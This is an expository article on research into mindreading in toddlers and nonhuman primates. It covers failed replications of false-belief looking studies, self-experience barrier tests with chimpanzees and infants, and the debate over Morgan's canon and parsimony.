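2. The bear watches the mouse enter the tunnel, then goes out through the door and stands with its back to the scene. While it is there, the mouse hides in the first box and moves to the second. The bear comes back without knowing where the mouse is.

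In both versions the bear then goes into the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds before the bear comes out. The researchers measured where participants looked during the freeze. If participants take account of what the bear knows, they should look more at the exit near the mouse when the bear knows the mouse is there. When the bear doesn't know, they might look equally at both exits, or look at the other exit because they expect the bear to go wrong. The researchers allowed for a general tendency to look towards the mouse, but expected it to be weaker when the bear didn't know where the mouse was.

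Forty-seven laboratories contributed data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The toddlers came from 37 of the laboratories. The analysis excluded about 36% of the toddlers tested, a much smaller share than in the study by Kampis and colleagues, who analysed only 49 of their 160. The new films also met their first requirement, because both age groups looked reliably to the correct exit in the last practice film.

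The main analysis used the first test film each participant saw. It estimated how much the bear's ignorance changed the proportion of looking time spent on the exit near the mouse. For adults the change was −0.20, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model) of −0.26 to −0.15. For toddlers it was +0.10, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.17. The following results for a typical participant are calculated from the model's coefficients.

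| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults: looking time on the mouse's exit | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers: looking time on the mouse's exit | 56% | 66% |
| Adults: first look to the mouse's exit | 62% | 40% |
| Toddlers: first look to the mouse's exit | 57% | 69% |

As the researchers had predicted, adults looked towards the mouse when the bear knew where it was, and towards the empty box when the bear didn't. Toddlers looked towards the mouse in both cases, and did so more when the bear didn't know.

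The consortium assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the results are under one model than under another. The comparison was between a model in which the bear's knowledge affected where people looked and one in which it did not. For adults the factor was over 1,000 on both measures. For toddlers it was 21.2 for looking time, which the researchers class as strong evidence, but only 2.4 for first looks, below their threshold of 3.

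The factor measures evidence for a difference in either direction. A value of 21.2 is therefore strong evidence that the two films affected toddlers' looking differently, but the difference was the opposite of the one predicted, so it doesn't show that toddlers understood ignorance. According to the preprint's abstract, toddlers did not differentiate between knowledge and ignorance "as predicted", and the summary would be wrong without those two words.

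### Explaining the toddlers

The researchers looked for groups of toddlers who behaved as predicted and found none. Neither age nor success in the practice films made a clear difference. The toddlers also weren't simply repeating the look they had made in the last practice film. The consortium offers several explanations but calls them all speculation after the fact.

One possible explanation is timing. When the bear was ignorant, slightly more time passed between the mouse's visit to the first box and the test, so toddlers may have forgotten the first box and looked more at the second. But memory improves between 18 and 27 months, so the older toddlers should have shown less of this effect, and there was no clear sign that they did.

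Alternatively, the film with the knowledgeable bear may have been too demanding. Toddlers had to notice that the bear left and came back, and that the mouse moved while the bear watched. Adults looked back and forth between the two animals during the move, especially when the bear was watching, while toddlers mostly followed the mouse. This fits the idea that toddlers missed what the bear saw. But toddlers who looked back and forth more often did no better in the test, which makes this explanation less convincing.

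Toddlers may also have misunderstood the film with the ignorant bear. The bear's back stayed visible through the doorway, so toddlers had to realise that it couldn't see the mouse. If they missed this, they would have treated the bear as knowing where the mouse was. That would explain why they looked towards the mouse, but not why they looked there more than in the other film.

Boredom explains the difference better. In all four practice films, the bear watched the mouse hide and went after it. Toddlers looked to the correct exit less often as these films went on, which suggests that they were losing interest. The test film repeated the story when the bear knew where the mouse was, but changed it when the bear was ignorant. The change may have revived the toddlers' interest, and they could respond to it without any idea of what the bear knew.

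The last suggestion credits toddlers with much more understanding. They may have realized that the bear didn't know where the mouse was, and that the mouse knew the bear didn't know. If they thought the chase was a friendly game, they may have looked at the mouse's side because they expected the mouse to signal to the bear. Nothing in the data directly supports this. The researchers propose testing it with animals that are less friendly to each other.

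The boredom explanation, which is lean, and the friendly-game explanation, which is very rich, both fit the unexpected result. The disagreement over how to interpret infants' successes therefore extends to a failure. Boredom is better supported for now, because the decline during practice is independent evidence for it.

The result is also a problem for the compromise suggested by Powell and colleagues, because toddlers who attribute knowledge and ignorance but not false belief should have done well on this test. Toddlers may still attribute knowledge and ignorance in other kinds of test. The consortium had warned in advance that its films were not the simplest possible, because it had designed them to match later films about true and false belief. It considers the films ready for testing adults on false belief, but wants to understand why the toddlers looked where they did before testing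 them on it too. A follow-up project is measuring toddlers' pupils and looking times after the bear has acted, so that they do not have to predict what it will do.

### Why a failed replication does not favour the lean view

Failed replications count against most of the lean accounts in this debate as well as the rich ones, because those lean accounts were proposed to explain why infants succeed. Perner and Ruffman suggested that infants pass by using a rule that people search for an object where they last saw it, and Heyes pointed to distraction and novelty instead. If toddlers don't look where a mistaken agent will go, the rule's prediction has failed, and so has the prediction that assumes they understand beliefs.

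In Kaltefleiter and colleagues' study with mouse films, a child who believes that animals search where they last saw the mouse should pass both kinds of false-belief film, and so should a child who attributes beliefs. The children passed only one kind, so the results count equally against both accounts, unless the films were too demanding for either ability to show. The results support a different lean account, on which children look where the mouse last was, because it predicts the pattern in both kinds of film, but they don't support lean accounts in general.

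According to Kulke and colleagues, a replication can fail either because people don't automatically track beliefs or because they do and the test isn't sensitive enough to detect it. Failures in practice films point to an insensitive test, and so do four-year-olds who can answer the spoken question but whose looks don't reflect the answer. But Kulke and colleagues also note that some results have replicated better in older children and adults than in infants, which suggests that participants who pass may be using ordinary, deliberate mindreading.

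The failures do hurt the rich interpretation in another way. Its defenders argue from many independent successes, and they can no longer count one that doesn't replicate. The 2007 result had been among the most cited. Sceptics who hold that infants learn rules about people's behaviour lose evidence too. Those who hold that children acquire the concept of belief at around four don't, because their view doesn't need any of the infant results to be real.

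A successful replication also doesn't settle whether the rich or the lean interpretation is right. In ManyBabies 2, where adults looked depended on whether the bear knew where the mouse was, but also on whether the bear had been facing the mouse. Replication establishes the pattern, but researchers need different controls to determine what explains it.

### Apes

None of these replication attempts tested apes, and Kampis and colleagues write that their failure to replicate doesn't cancel the positive results from other primates. The positive results they list for false belief in apes come from two experiments, the King Kong films of 2016 and a related test from 2019. Four researchers worked on both, including Christopher Krupenye and Fumihiro Kano, so the second experiment is not an independent replication of the first. The team also repeated the haystack films with the same apes, and the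 result was not significant by itself.

Kampis and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which Hayashi and colleagues reported that macaques looked ahead to where a mistaken agent would go. This result gives the method independent support, but it concerns another species and conflicts with earlier studies of monkeys' looking behavior.

The evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what others see and know comes from many more designs, and some of those experiments included controls that replicated an earlier finding. But most of it comes from Tomasello, Call and their colleagues, who usually tested about ten animals at a time. The 2007 toddler result looked at least as strong as the 2016 ape result until a larger study, with some of the same authors, failed to reproduce it. The ape result has not yet been tested in a study that large, which would be hard to arrange because so few apes are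 available.

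## Tests that rely on the subject's own experience

Subjects may have learned behaviour rules by watching others. Toddlers may have learned where people look for lost things by watching them for a year or more, and chimpanzees may have learned over many meals that dominants go for food they are facing. Some experiments try to remove this source of knowledge by using a barrier that the subject has tried for itself but has never seen anyone else encounter.

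### Goggles with coloured rims

Heyes described such an experiment in a 1998 article, in which she found no reliable evidence of mindreading in the previous twenty years of primate research. Chimpanzees first get used to wearing two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair is opaque and the wearer can see through the other, but from a distance they differ only in the colour of their rims. The red pair is opaque for half of the animals, and the blue pair is opaque for the other half. No animal sees anyone else wearing goggles before the test.

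The test itself builds on a game in which the chimpanzee has to find food in one of four containers.

1. One of two trainers leaves the room, and a third person hides the food. The chimpanzee sees this happen but can't see which container the food goes into.
2. The trainer comes back, and each trainer points to a container. The chimpanzee gets the food only if it follows the one who stayed, and it plays until it does so reliably.
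3. On occasional test trials both trainers stay in the room and put on goggles while the third person hides the food. One wears red rims and the other blue.

A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer wearing the goggles that the chimpanzee could see through when it wore them. Heyes would reward the animals on all the test trials or on none, whichever trainer they followed, so that they couldn't learn during the test that choosing one colour of goggles led to a reward.

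On a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis, the only useful thing the subject can observe here is the colour of a rim. It would need a rule that people wearing blue rims point to the right container, but it has had no chance to learn that rule and can't plausibly have inherited it. This is why Povinelli and Vonk recommended their version with buckets.

Researchers could learn much less from a failure on the test than from a pass. Whiten (1998), in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection*, called it an excellent test, given adequate controls, but of only one kind of mindreading, the projection of one's own experience onto others. Gergely Csibra added that an animal might fail because it applied mental concepts to others but not to itself. A chimpanzee might also pass without mindreading, because it disliked being in the dark and so avoided anyone wearing the goggles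 that had blocked its own sight. Heyes suggested replacing the goggles with one-way and two-way silvered screens if the animals did not get over this dislike.

### Blindfolds for toddlers

Human infants were the first to pass a test of this kind. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2008 study in which Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks gave 18-month-olds experience with one of two blindfolds. Both looked opaque from the outside, but a person could see through the "trick" blindfold when it was close to the eyes. A blindfolded experimenter then turned towards one of two objects. Over four trials, infants gained a point each time they looked first at the same object and lost one each time they looked first at the other, so totals could range from −4 to 4. Infants who knew the opaque blindfold averaged close to 0, and those who knew the trick blindfold averaged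 1.04.

Gaze following only concerns what someone can see now. Kano and colleagues report that in 2011 Atsushi Senju, Southgate, Csibra and others combined the same trick with a false-belief film. One group of 18-month-olds tried on an opaque blindfold and another group a trick one. Both then watched a film in which an actor sees where an object is and puts on a blindfold before the object disappears. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where she would think the object was.

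Both groups saw the same film, so no rule about the actor's visible behaviour can explain why their looking differed. A habit of looking where the object last was cannot explain the difference either, because in the version of the film that Senju and colleagues used, that habit would produce the correct look in both groups. However, the result depends on a method that later failed to reproduce the 2007 toddler finding, which is a reason to give it less weight than its design alone would justify.

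Heyes still found lean explanations for it. She mainly suggested that the actor's blindfold distracted the infants who had worn an opaque one more than it distracted the others. Those infants would then have been more likely to miss the object's removal and to look where they themselves thought it still was. She also pointed out that the blindfolds may have resembled cloth the infants knew from home, so the infants could have drawn on what they had seen people do around it. She added that the experimenter may have acted slightly differently when introducing the two blindfolds.

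### Visors, masks and boxes for chimpanzees

Chimpanzees did badly at first. Penn and Povinelli reported that in a version of the test using buckets with either opaque or see-through visors, the chimpanzees showed no preference for begging from the person who could see them.

Karg and colleagues followed the infant procedure as closely as they could with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The experimenter spent eight minutes holding a mask, shaped like a hand mirror, between the animal's eyes and various toys and pieces of fruit. The mask was either opaque or made of fly screen that the chimpanzee could see through. The next day the animal met the other kind of mask in a frame of a different colour. In the test, the experimenter held the mask to her face, turned towards one of two toys and kept still for seven seconds. (The mask was always really opaque at this point, so the experimenter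 saw no more in one condition than in the other.)

The chimpanzees looked at the toy she was facing in about 60% of trials and at the other toy in about 33%, whichever mask they had tried (P = 0.913). In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees had followed a person's gaze in about 60% of trials when the person looked through a window, but in about 30% when an opaque barrier stood half a metre from her face. The chimpanzees in Uganda therefore treated both masks much like windows. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze is quick and nearly automatic for an ape and takes little effort, and that chimpanzees rarely meet a flat barrier held against a face. If either suggestion is right, this is a poor test for chimpanzees, though the team offered both after seeing the result.

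The second experiment gave the chimpanzees time to think and an incentive to choose well. A person sat opposite the chimpanzee with a box of food on each side of her, and pulled the food away if she saw a hand in either box. Each box had a lid between her eyes and the food. In the main condition, one lid was opaque and the other was several layers of black fly screen. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. Once they were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, although the person could still see through the screen. A green frame on one lid helped the chimpanzee tell them apart.

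Eighteen chimpanzees each made 24 choices in this condition. They reached into the box with the opaque lid somewhat more often than chance (P = 0.036), and did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent. When the person left the room, the chimpanzees had no preference between an opaque lid and a transparent one. They apparently treated the screen as something she could see through, although they couldn't see through it themselves at that moment.

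The chimpanzees had only a small preference for the opaque lid, choosing it about 56% of the time, or roughly one and a half more times in 24 than if they had guessed. Only six of the 18 animals leaned towards it in both the screen and the transparent conditions. The experiment also departed from Heyes's design, because only the opaque box ever gave them food when the person was there, so they could have learned during the test which lid to choose. Karg and colleagues found no improvement from the first session to the second, but with so weak a preference, a gradual improvement would be hard to detect. The researchers ran the test without the person only with the transparent lid, so they can't rule out that the chimpanzees had another reason to avoid the screen.

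Ravens may be able to do something similar. Kano and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner, in which ravens used their own experience of looking through a peephole to guard their food stores against competitors they couldn't see. Because the competitors were out of sight, the ravens can't have been relying on the direction of a competitor's head.

### The cloth barrier

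Kano and colleagues combined this design with the false-belief film that apes had watched in 2016. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans in Japan and Leipzig, and compared two groups.

1. Each ape watches two practice films in which a man sees King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes and then gets it out.
2. An experimenter wheels in a tall frame covered with white cloth and shows the ape food and other objects, first beside it and then behind it, for about five minutes. For 23 apes the cloth is opaque. For the other 24 it is mesh that they can see through from close up. From further away the two frames look the same.
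3. On a later day, after a short reminder, every ape sees the same test film. The man brings a barrier of this kind into the scene and watches King Kong put the object in the first box. He hurries behind the barrier, with his legs still showing. King Kong moves the object to the second box, takes it out again and leaves with it.
4. The man comes back and reaches between the two boxes.

If the man couldn't see through the barrier, he should still think the object is in the first box. If he could see through it, he knows the object is gone, so there is no reason to expect him to try either box.

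Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at the boxes during the reach, 13 that had experienced the opaque barrier and 17 that had experienced the mesh. The two groups' first looks did not differ significantly (P = 0.46), but the opaque group favoured the first box more than the mesh group did, as measured by the differential looking score (P = 0.033). The opaque group's score was reliably above zero (P = 0.019), while the mesh group's was not (P = 0.42).

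This positive result is not strong. The team used two measures, and only one showed the effect. A simple correction for using two measures doubles the P value to 0.066, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Kano and colleagues answer that the looking score has given more consistent results than first looks in studies with humans, and that it gives apes longer to form an expectation. The design also changed during the study. The apes at one site were first tested with a black barrier, but one chimpanzee was afraid of it and its mesh was hard to see through, so the team switched to a white barrier and analysed only those trials. The apes that had the extra trial with the black barrier did not behave significantly differently from the rest.

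Two other features make the result more convincing. The team deliberately used the version of the film that had caused more trouble in replications with humans. In that version the right answer is the object's first location, so an ape that simply looked where the object last was would get it wrong. The result also resembled the earlier one. When three apes that had already seen this version in 2016 are excluded, the opaque group averaged 0.52, compared with 0.65 for the apes that saw it in 2016.

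Kano and colleagues designed the procedure with Heyes's objections in mind. They chose cloth the apes didn't usually see. At each site, the same person introduced both barriers with the same movements and moved objects behind them along the same paths. They also measured how long the apes looked at the barrier and the boxes during each event in the film, and found no difference between the groups. Unequal distraction is therefore a less likely explanation of the apes' results than of the infants'. It isn't quite excluded, because Heyes's account also involves forgetting, and an ape can look at an event and still fail to remember it. Fear of the dark doesn't explain the results either, since an ape that dislikes a barrier has no reason to look at one box rather than the other.

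### What the barrier teaches

The philosophical objection to these tests is that a subject could pass them without attributing sight to anyone. As Lurz presents it, an ape may learn from its experience with the barrier only whether the barrier blocks the line between a pair of eyes and an object. The ape can then apply what it already knows, that others tend not to react to an object when that line is blocked.

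The objection works only if an ape can recognise a barrier as opaque without using the idea of seeing. Roche reports Lurz's suggestion that the ape could have a primitive category, "blocker". It would judge that a barrier is a blocker if it remembers that an object is behind the barrier but can't see it, and that the barrier isn't a blocker if it can see the object. The ape would use its eyes to sort barriers this way, but it wouldn't need to think about its own or anyone else's seeing.

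Csibra had raised a similar worry when Heyes first proposed the goggles, and compared eyes with a camera. We can predict what a camera will record from where it points and what is in front of it, without supposing that the camera knows anything. In Csibra's view, a subject has a mental concept of seeing only if it thinks that seeing changes how an agent represents the world, not just how the agent is disposed to behave.

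Kano and colleagues concede that a sceptic can rewrite the familiar rule to cover their false-belief film, even though the subject has to predict a specific mistake. The new rule would be that agents search in the last place to which they had a line of sight that no known blocker interrupted. If the barrier is a blocker, that place is the first box. If it isn't, the man last had a clear line of sight to the object as King Kong carried it away, so the rule picks out neither box. Attributing beliefs to the man leads to the same predictions.

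Meltzoff and Brooks reply that the subject at least learns how the barrier affects its own vision and applies this to others, which goes beyond learning a physical fact about cloth. Karg and colleagues add that when their chimpanzees chose, the screen looked opaque to them, so they may have had to imagine how it looked from the person's side. But a chimpanzee that had earlier judged that the screen didn't block the view could simply remember this, however the screen looked later.

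Even so, the sceptic's rule now has to be much broader. In the food-competition experiments, the rule could be a list of cues, such as a turned head or a wall, each tied to what others had done before. An animal with only such a list would have no use for what it learned behind the cloth, because that experience taught it nothing about how others behave. To pass, it needs a general category of things that block a view, which it fills from its own experience, and it must assume that these things block others' views too. An animal with a rule this broad probably counts as attributing seeing by Penn and Povinelli's definition of mindreading, but these tests don't meet Csibra's higher standard.

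The tests narrow the sceptic's options much less for belief. The results still fit a rule about where an agent last saw something, if "saw" means having a clear line of gaze, and they also fit the idea that apes track registrations. Kano and colleagues accept the second point and call for tests of false beliefs about an object's identity.

Someone facing a mirror can see what is behind her, so mirrors can help separate seeing from a straight line of gaze. In 2018 Lurz, Krachun and colleagues published an experiment in which chimpanzees gestured to humans in mirrors, and Kano and colleagues cite it as evidence against the line-of-gaze explanation. To keep that explanation, a sceptic would have to let the line bend at reflecting surfaces, which would make it even more like an account of seeing.

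### How things look to someone else

Lurz and the psychologist Carla Krachun proposed a different kind of test in 2011, based on illusions. If an agent doesn't know that an object's appearance is misleading, that appearance predicts the agent's behavior better than the object's real properties do. Two agents can have equally clear lines of gaze to the object and still act differently if only one of them knows about the illusion.

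In one experiment, a chimpanzee watches someone put a large grape in one glass container and a small grape in another. A human competitor then arrives, faces the chimpanzee across the containers, and looks at the grapes through the glass. One of two bells signals who will choose first. During practice, the chimpanzee learns that the competitor always goes for the large grape when he chooses first. The competitor sometimes fails to get it out, which gives the chimpanzee a reason to watch him.

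In the test, a container that makes things look smaller holds a large grape, and one that makes things look bigger holds a small grape. The experimenters record which container the chimpanzee chooses when it goes first, and where it looks when the bell gives the competitor first choice.

| What the chimpanzee goes by | Its own choice | The container it expects the competitor to choose |
|---|---|---|
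| Real size for itself, apparent size for the competitor | Shrinking | Magnifying |
| Real size for both | Shrinking | Shrinking |
| Apparent size for both | Magnifying | Magnifying |

Lurz and Krachun argue that only a chimpanzee that understands how the grapes look to the competitor should show the pattern in the first row. A behaviour reader has learned that the competitor takes the larger grape, but it has only its own belief about which grape is larger, so it should expect him to choose the container it would choose itself.

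Roche found another way the chimpanzee could produce the choices in the first row. In practice, the larger grape also looks larger, so the chimpanzee could learn that the competitor takes the grape that looks larger to the chimpanzee. It would then choose the shrinking container for itself and expect him to choose the magnifying one, without considering how anything looks to him. A reviewer of Roche's paper suggested that the chimpanzee might instead believe that the grapes really change size in the containers and change back when they come out. It would then want the grape that will grow and expect the competitor to take the one that is large at the moment.

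Roche considered two ways to repair the test. The first is to let the competitor watch the baiting too. A mindreading chimpanzee should then realise that he isn't fooled and expect him to choose the shrinking container, while a chimpanzee that goes by how things look to itself should still expect him to choose the magnifying one. This separates the two hypotheses, but the chimpanzee now has to judge what the competitor believes as well as what he sees, which is harder than the ability the experiment was meant to measure. The second is to put a panel between the competitor and the grapes. Both hypotheses then predict that the chimpanzee will expect no particular choice, because even a chimpanzee with no notion of appearance can learn that individuals rarely choose between things when they have no clear line of gaze to them.

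Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, defends the test against a related objection from Andrews, who thinks that the chimpanzees may simply learn to expect the competitor to take the large-looking grape. Danón answers that a chimpanzee is already reading minds in some way if it distinguishes how the grape looks from how it is and expects the competitor to go by the look. This reply is fair if the chimpanzee thinks of how the grape looks to the competitor, but it doesn't apply to Roche's chimpanzee, which thinks only of how the grape looks to itself.

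Lurz and Krachun had not run the experiment when Roche wrote in 2013, and in 2016 Danón still described it as something researchers would have to try. She reports some reasons for optimism. Lurz and colleagues argued that a false perception should be easier to attribute than a false belief, because its cause is in front of the agent and the chimpanzee doesn't have to work out what the agent inferred from earlier evidence. In a 2009 study by Krachun and others, about a third of the chimpanzees could distinguish how something looked from how it really was. But many of the others might fail the test because the containers fool them too, whatever they understand about the competitor.

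Roche suspects that any experiment able to exclude every such rival hypothesis would be impractical because it would be too demanding for the animals. He doesn't think researchers need such an experiment to conclude that some nonhuman primates read minds. They can also compare the hypotheses by how simple they are, how much they explain and how well they predict.

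## Parsimony, Morgan's canon and anthropofabulation

Roche proposed comparing mindreading and behaviour reading partly by how simple they are. Each side claims that its hypothesis is simpler, and both can be right because they count different things. Many psychologists also rely on an older rule, Morgan's canon, which favours the "lower" of two explanations. People often take it for a rule about simplicity, but Morgan rejected that idea.

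### Morgan's rule and his reasons

C. Lloyd Morgan was a British geologist and zoologist who helped found comparative psychology, which compares human and animal minds. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he wrote that we may not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by a lower one. He ranked reason highest, which requires thinking about relations, such as the one expressed by "therefore". Intelligence, by which he meant learning from experience through association, ranked below it.

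Fitzpatrick and Goodrich explain in *Building a science of animal minds* that Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn, by trial and error, to open a latched gate with his head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might think that Tony understood the latch.

Morgan's main reason for the canon was evolutionary. Higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so a given species may not have evolved the higher ones yet, and researchers shouldn't assume it has without good grounds. He also expected evolution to suit each species' mind to its way of life. A dog might surpass humans in one faculty, fall short in another and lack a third. Psychologists could easily miss this because the only mind they know directly is their own. Morgan compared them to a chronometer that has to explain all other timepieces by its own works, and so would never guess that some clocks run on falling weights.

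Morgan agreed that it may often be simpler to credit an animal with reason than to trace its behaviour to a long series of associations, but he wrote that the simplicity of an explanation "is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would explain the canyon of the Colorado more simply than a river wearing away rock for ages, but geologists accept that the river formed it. The explanation by reason also looks simple only because it assumes a complicated mind.

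In a later version of the text, Morgan added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher processes. Human adults certainly read minds, so the canon doesn't rule out explaining their results in the dot-perspective task that way, although the experiments with arrows and light bulbs show that a lower explanation can still be right about a particular result. For chimpanzees, the addition has to be applied to each mental state separately. Good evidence from masks and barriers that they attribute seeing would allow the food competitions to be explained that way, but the canon would still restrict explanations on which they attribute beliefs.

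### From "lower" to "simpler"

Morgan first announced the rule in 1892, and his reasons may then have been different. Radick (2000), in *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason*, argues that the canon rested on a doctrine of the philologist Max Müller, who held that reason and language go together and that only humans have them. In 1893 Morgan wrote that he would not be ashamed to change his mind about animal reason before the end of the year. Radick connects this remark with Richard Garner, an American naturalist who had gone to the Congo to record the "speech" of wild apes on a phonograph. If Garner had succeeded, Morgan would have lost his grounds for the canon. In 1894 he defended it by evolution alone, without mentioning language. (Garner had been unable to take a phonograph with him, and a journalist later accused him of fraud.)

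Morgan was also unclear about what to do when both explanations fit. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich point out that he sometimes used the canon only to say that nobody had yet supported the higher explanation, and at other times to say that we must accept the lower one. They think he meant it above all as a call for experiments on how behaviour develops, like those he had done on young chicks.

Later psychologists mostly took the canon as a reason to choose the lower explanation. Margaret Washburn's 1908 textbook compared following it to tipping a boat one way because someone is pulling on the other side. She reasoned that people readily imagine that animals think as they do, so psychologists should lean the other way. In 1998 the ethologist Aubrey Manning summarised the canon as a rule against using complex psychological processes when simpler ones will serve. This replaces Morgan's "lower" with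 "simpler", a word he had argued against. Behaviour reading may well be lower than mindreading in Morgan's sense, if mindreading evolved from it, but whether it is also simpler depends on how one measures simplicity.

### Counting steps

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the two hypotheses about the food competitions as causal chains, which Andrews (2016) reproduces in *Snipping or Editing?*. D is the dominant chimpanzee and S is the subordinate.

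- Behaviour reading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's behaviour
- Mindreading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's mind → S's behaviour

The behaviour-reading chain is one step shorter than the mindreading chain. Povinelli and Vonk think the extra step explains nothing that the other steps don't. If they are right, a theorist can leave it out.

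Sober argued in *Parsimony and models of animal minds* (2009) that the preference for lower explanations needs refining. He later proposed testing whether the extra step of mindreading affects behaviour by giving the same chimpanzees two food-stealing tasks in quick succession, one with opaque and clear tunnels and one with quiet and noisy doors. A mindreader could connect the tasks through the thought that the competitor will notice her, whereas an animal with separate rules for tunnels and doors would have nothing to connect them.

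Suppose that chimpanzees choose correctly 80% of the time in each task. If they use two unconnected rules, they choose the quiet door 80% of the time whichever tunnel they chose. Suppose instead that on half of the occasions a chimpanzee thinks about what the competitor will notice and always chooses correctly in both tasks, and that on the other half she chooses correctly 60% of the time in each. She still averages 80% in each task, but she picks the quiet door 85% of the time after choosing the opaque tunnel and only 60% of the time after choosing the clear one. A link between the two choices would therefore be evidence of a shared state behind them.

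Andrews replies that behaviour readers could show the same link. An animal could have one broad behavioural category for everything that gets it caught, such as "detection", in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee may remember that she kept her food when she stayed behind a rock and when she suppressed her food call, and conclude that she should avoid detection. Povinelli and Vonk's behaviour reader has a large, connected store of knowledge about what others do, so it could well form such a category. A chimpanzee that is alert or hungry in one task will probably still be so a minute later in the other, which would also produce a link.

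Andrews also questions the diagram. She thinks that in some cases knowing the regularities in how others behave is already knowing about their mental states. A mindreader then has the same number of steps as a behaviour reader, with different content in one of them, so counting steps doesn't favour either hypothesis. This argument is convincing for a behaviour reader that groups hearing with seeing, but less so for an animal with a few fixed rules, which lacks something that a mindreader has.

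### Counting links

Sober's chain has only one cue and one response, but Andrew Whiten considered animals that respond to many cues in many ways. A chimpanzee might notice four things: whether another's eyes are open, which way the other is facing, whether something opaque is in the way, and whether it is dark. Each could affect four decisions: whether to steal, beg, hide something or make a gesture. If the chimpanzee connects every cue directly to every decision, it needs 4 × 4 = 16 links. If the cues instead feed into one internal state, roughly "he can see this", and that state feeds into the decisions, the chimpanzee needs only 4 + 4 = 8 links.

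| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

Behaviour reading is simpler when there is one cue and one response, as in Sober's diagram, but positing an internal state is simpler when there are three or more of each, and its advantage grows as more are added. This makes precise Tomasello and Call's complaint that sceptics need a new rule for each experiment. The two sides can also disagree about which account of the same animal is simpler because one considers a single experiment and the other considers all of them together.

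However, a shared state reduces the number of links whatever it represents. A behaviour reader that groups the cues under "clear line of gaze" also needs only eight links. According to *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, sceptics typically accept Whiten's treatment as a minimum for genuine theory of mind, and on that treatment an animal can qualify by linking situations that look sufficiently different. On a stricter standard, the lower count favours a shared state but doesn't settle whether that state represents seeing. The argument also assumes that every cue bears on every decision. If only six of the sixteen combinations ever mattered to a chimpanzee, six direct links would be enough, which is fewer than the eight needed with a shared state.

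Fewer links might help the animal as well as simplify the theory. According to *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), Clatterbuck thinks Sober's approach doesn't answer the logical problem, and she applies standards for choosing between scientific models to the models in chimpanzees' heads. Statisticians penalise a model for each quantity it has to estimate from data, because a model with many such quantities tends to fit accidents in past observations and then predict badly. A chimpanzee with sixteen separate links faces the same risk, so a mindreading model with fewer links could give it an adaptive advantage. This is a reason such a model might have evolved, but it isn't evidence that it did.

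### Counting evolutionary changes

Chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago. When biologists find the same trait in two close relatives, they usually assume it evolved once, in a common ancestor. If humans avoid being seen because they understand seeing, and chimpanzees avoid being seen in much the same situations, one shared mechanism seems to require less evolutionary change than two different ones.

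Povinelli and Vonk acknowledge this argument and write that it "will not help". Whether it helps depends on what the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already do. If the ancestor could not predict what others would do, the argument favours mindreading in both species. Mindreading could then have evolved once, before the lineages separated, whereas mindreading in humans and behaviour-reading in chimpanzees would have required two separate changes. But Povinelli and Vonk suppose that the ancestor already read behaviour and that humans later added mindreading. On that supposition, both explanations require one change, because mindreading evolved once, either before the lineages separated or afterwards in humans only.

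Povinelli and Jesse Bering also pointed out in 2002 that human bodies and brains have changed dramatically over roughly the last four million years. If some of those changes produced new cognitive systems, researchers who look only for similarities will miss what is distinctive about humans and about chimpanzees. Dewey objects in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors* that this is a hunch held in advance of the evidence. That seems right, but expecting similarity is the same kind of hunch, so close kinship gives us little more than a reason to take chimpanzee mindreading seriously.

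### What a tie does to a probability

An example with invented numbers makes it clearer what these arguments can and can't do. A researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that apes attribute seeing to others and an 80% chance that they only read behaviour. An experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 0.7 on both hypotheses. The joint probability of mindreading and this result is 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14, and that of behaviour reading and this result is 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56. The updated probability of mindreading is therefore 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.56) = 0.20, the same as before the experiment.

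So the sceptics are right that a result both hypotheses predict doesn't support mindreading, but it doesn't support behaviour reading either. The researcher should still think there is a one in five chance that apes attribute seeing. She can keep that estimate if she follows the canon by withholding judgement, but if she follows it by accepting the lower explanation, she treats an 80% chance of behaviour reading as a certainty.

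Now suppose she runs an experiment with a barrier that apes have looked through themselves, like the cloth barrier of Kano and colleagues. Suppose also that the result has a probability of 0.7 if apes attribute seeing but 0.4 if they only read behaviour. The updated probability of mindreading is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.32), or about 0.30.

The figure of 0.4 needs a justification, because some behaviour readers would pass the test. An ape with a broad rule about anything that blocks a view would have the same 0.7 chance of passing as a mindreader, while an ape with only a narrow list of cues would usually fail. If we assign 40% of the probability for behaviour reading to the broad rule and give an ape with the narrow list a 0.2 chance of passing, the average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

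| | Before | Chance of the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes attribute seeing | 20% | 0.7 | 30% |
| Apes use a broad rule about blocked views | 32% | 0.7 | 49% |
| Apes use a narrow list of cues | 48% | 0.2 | 21% |

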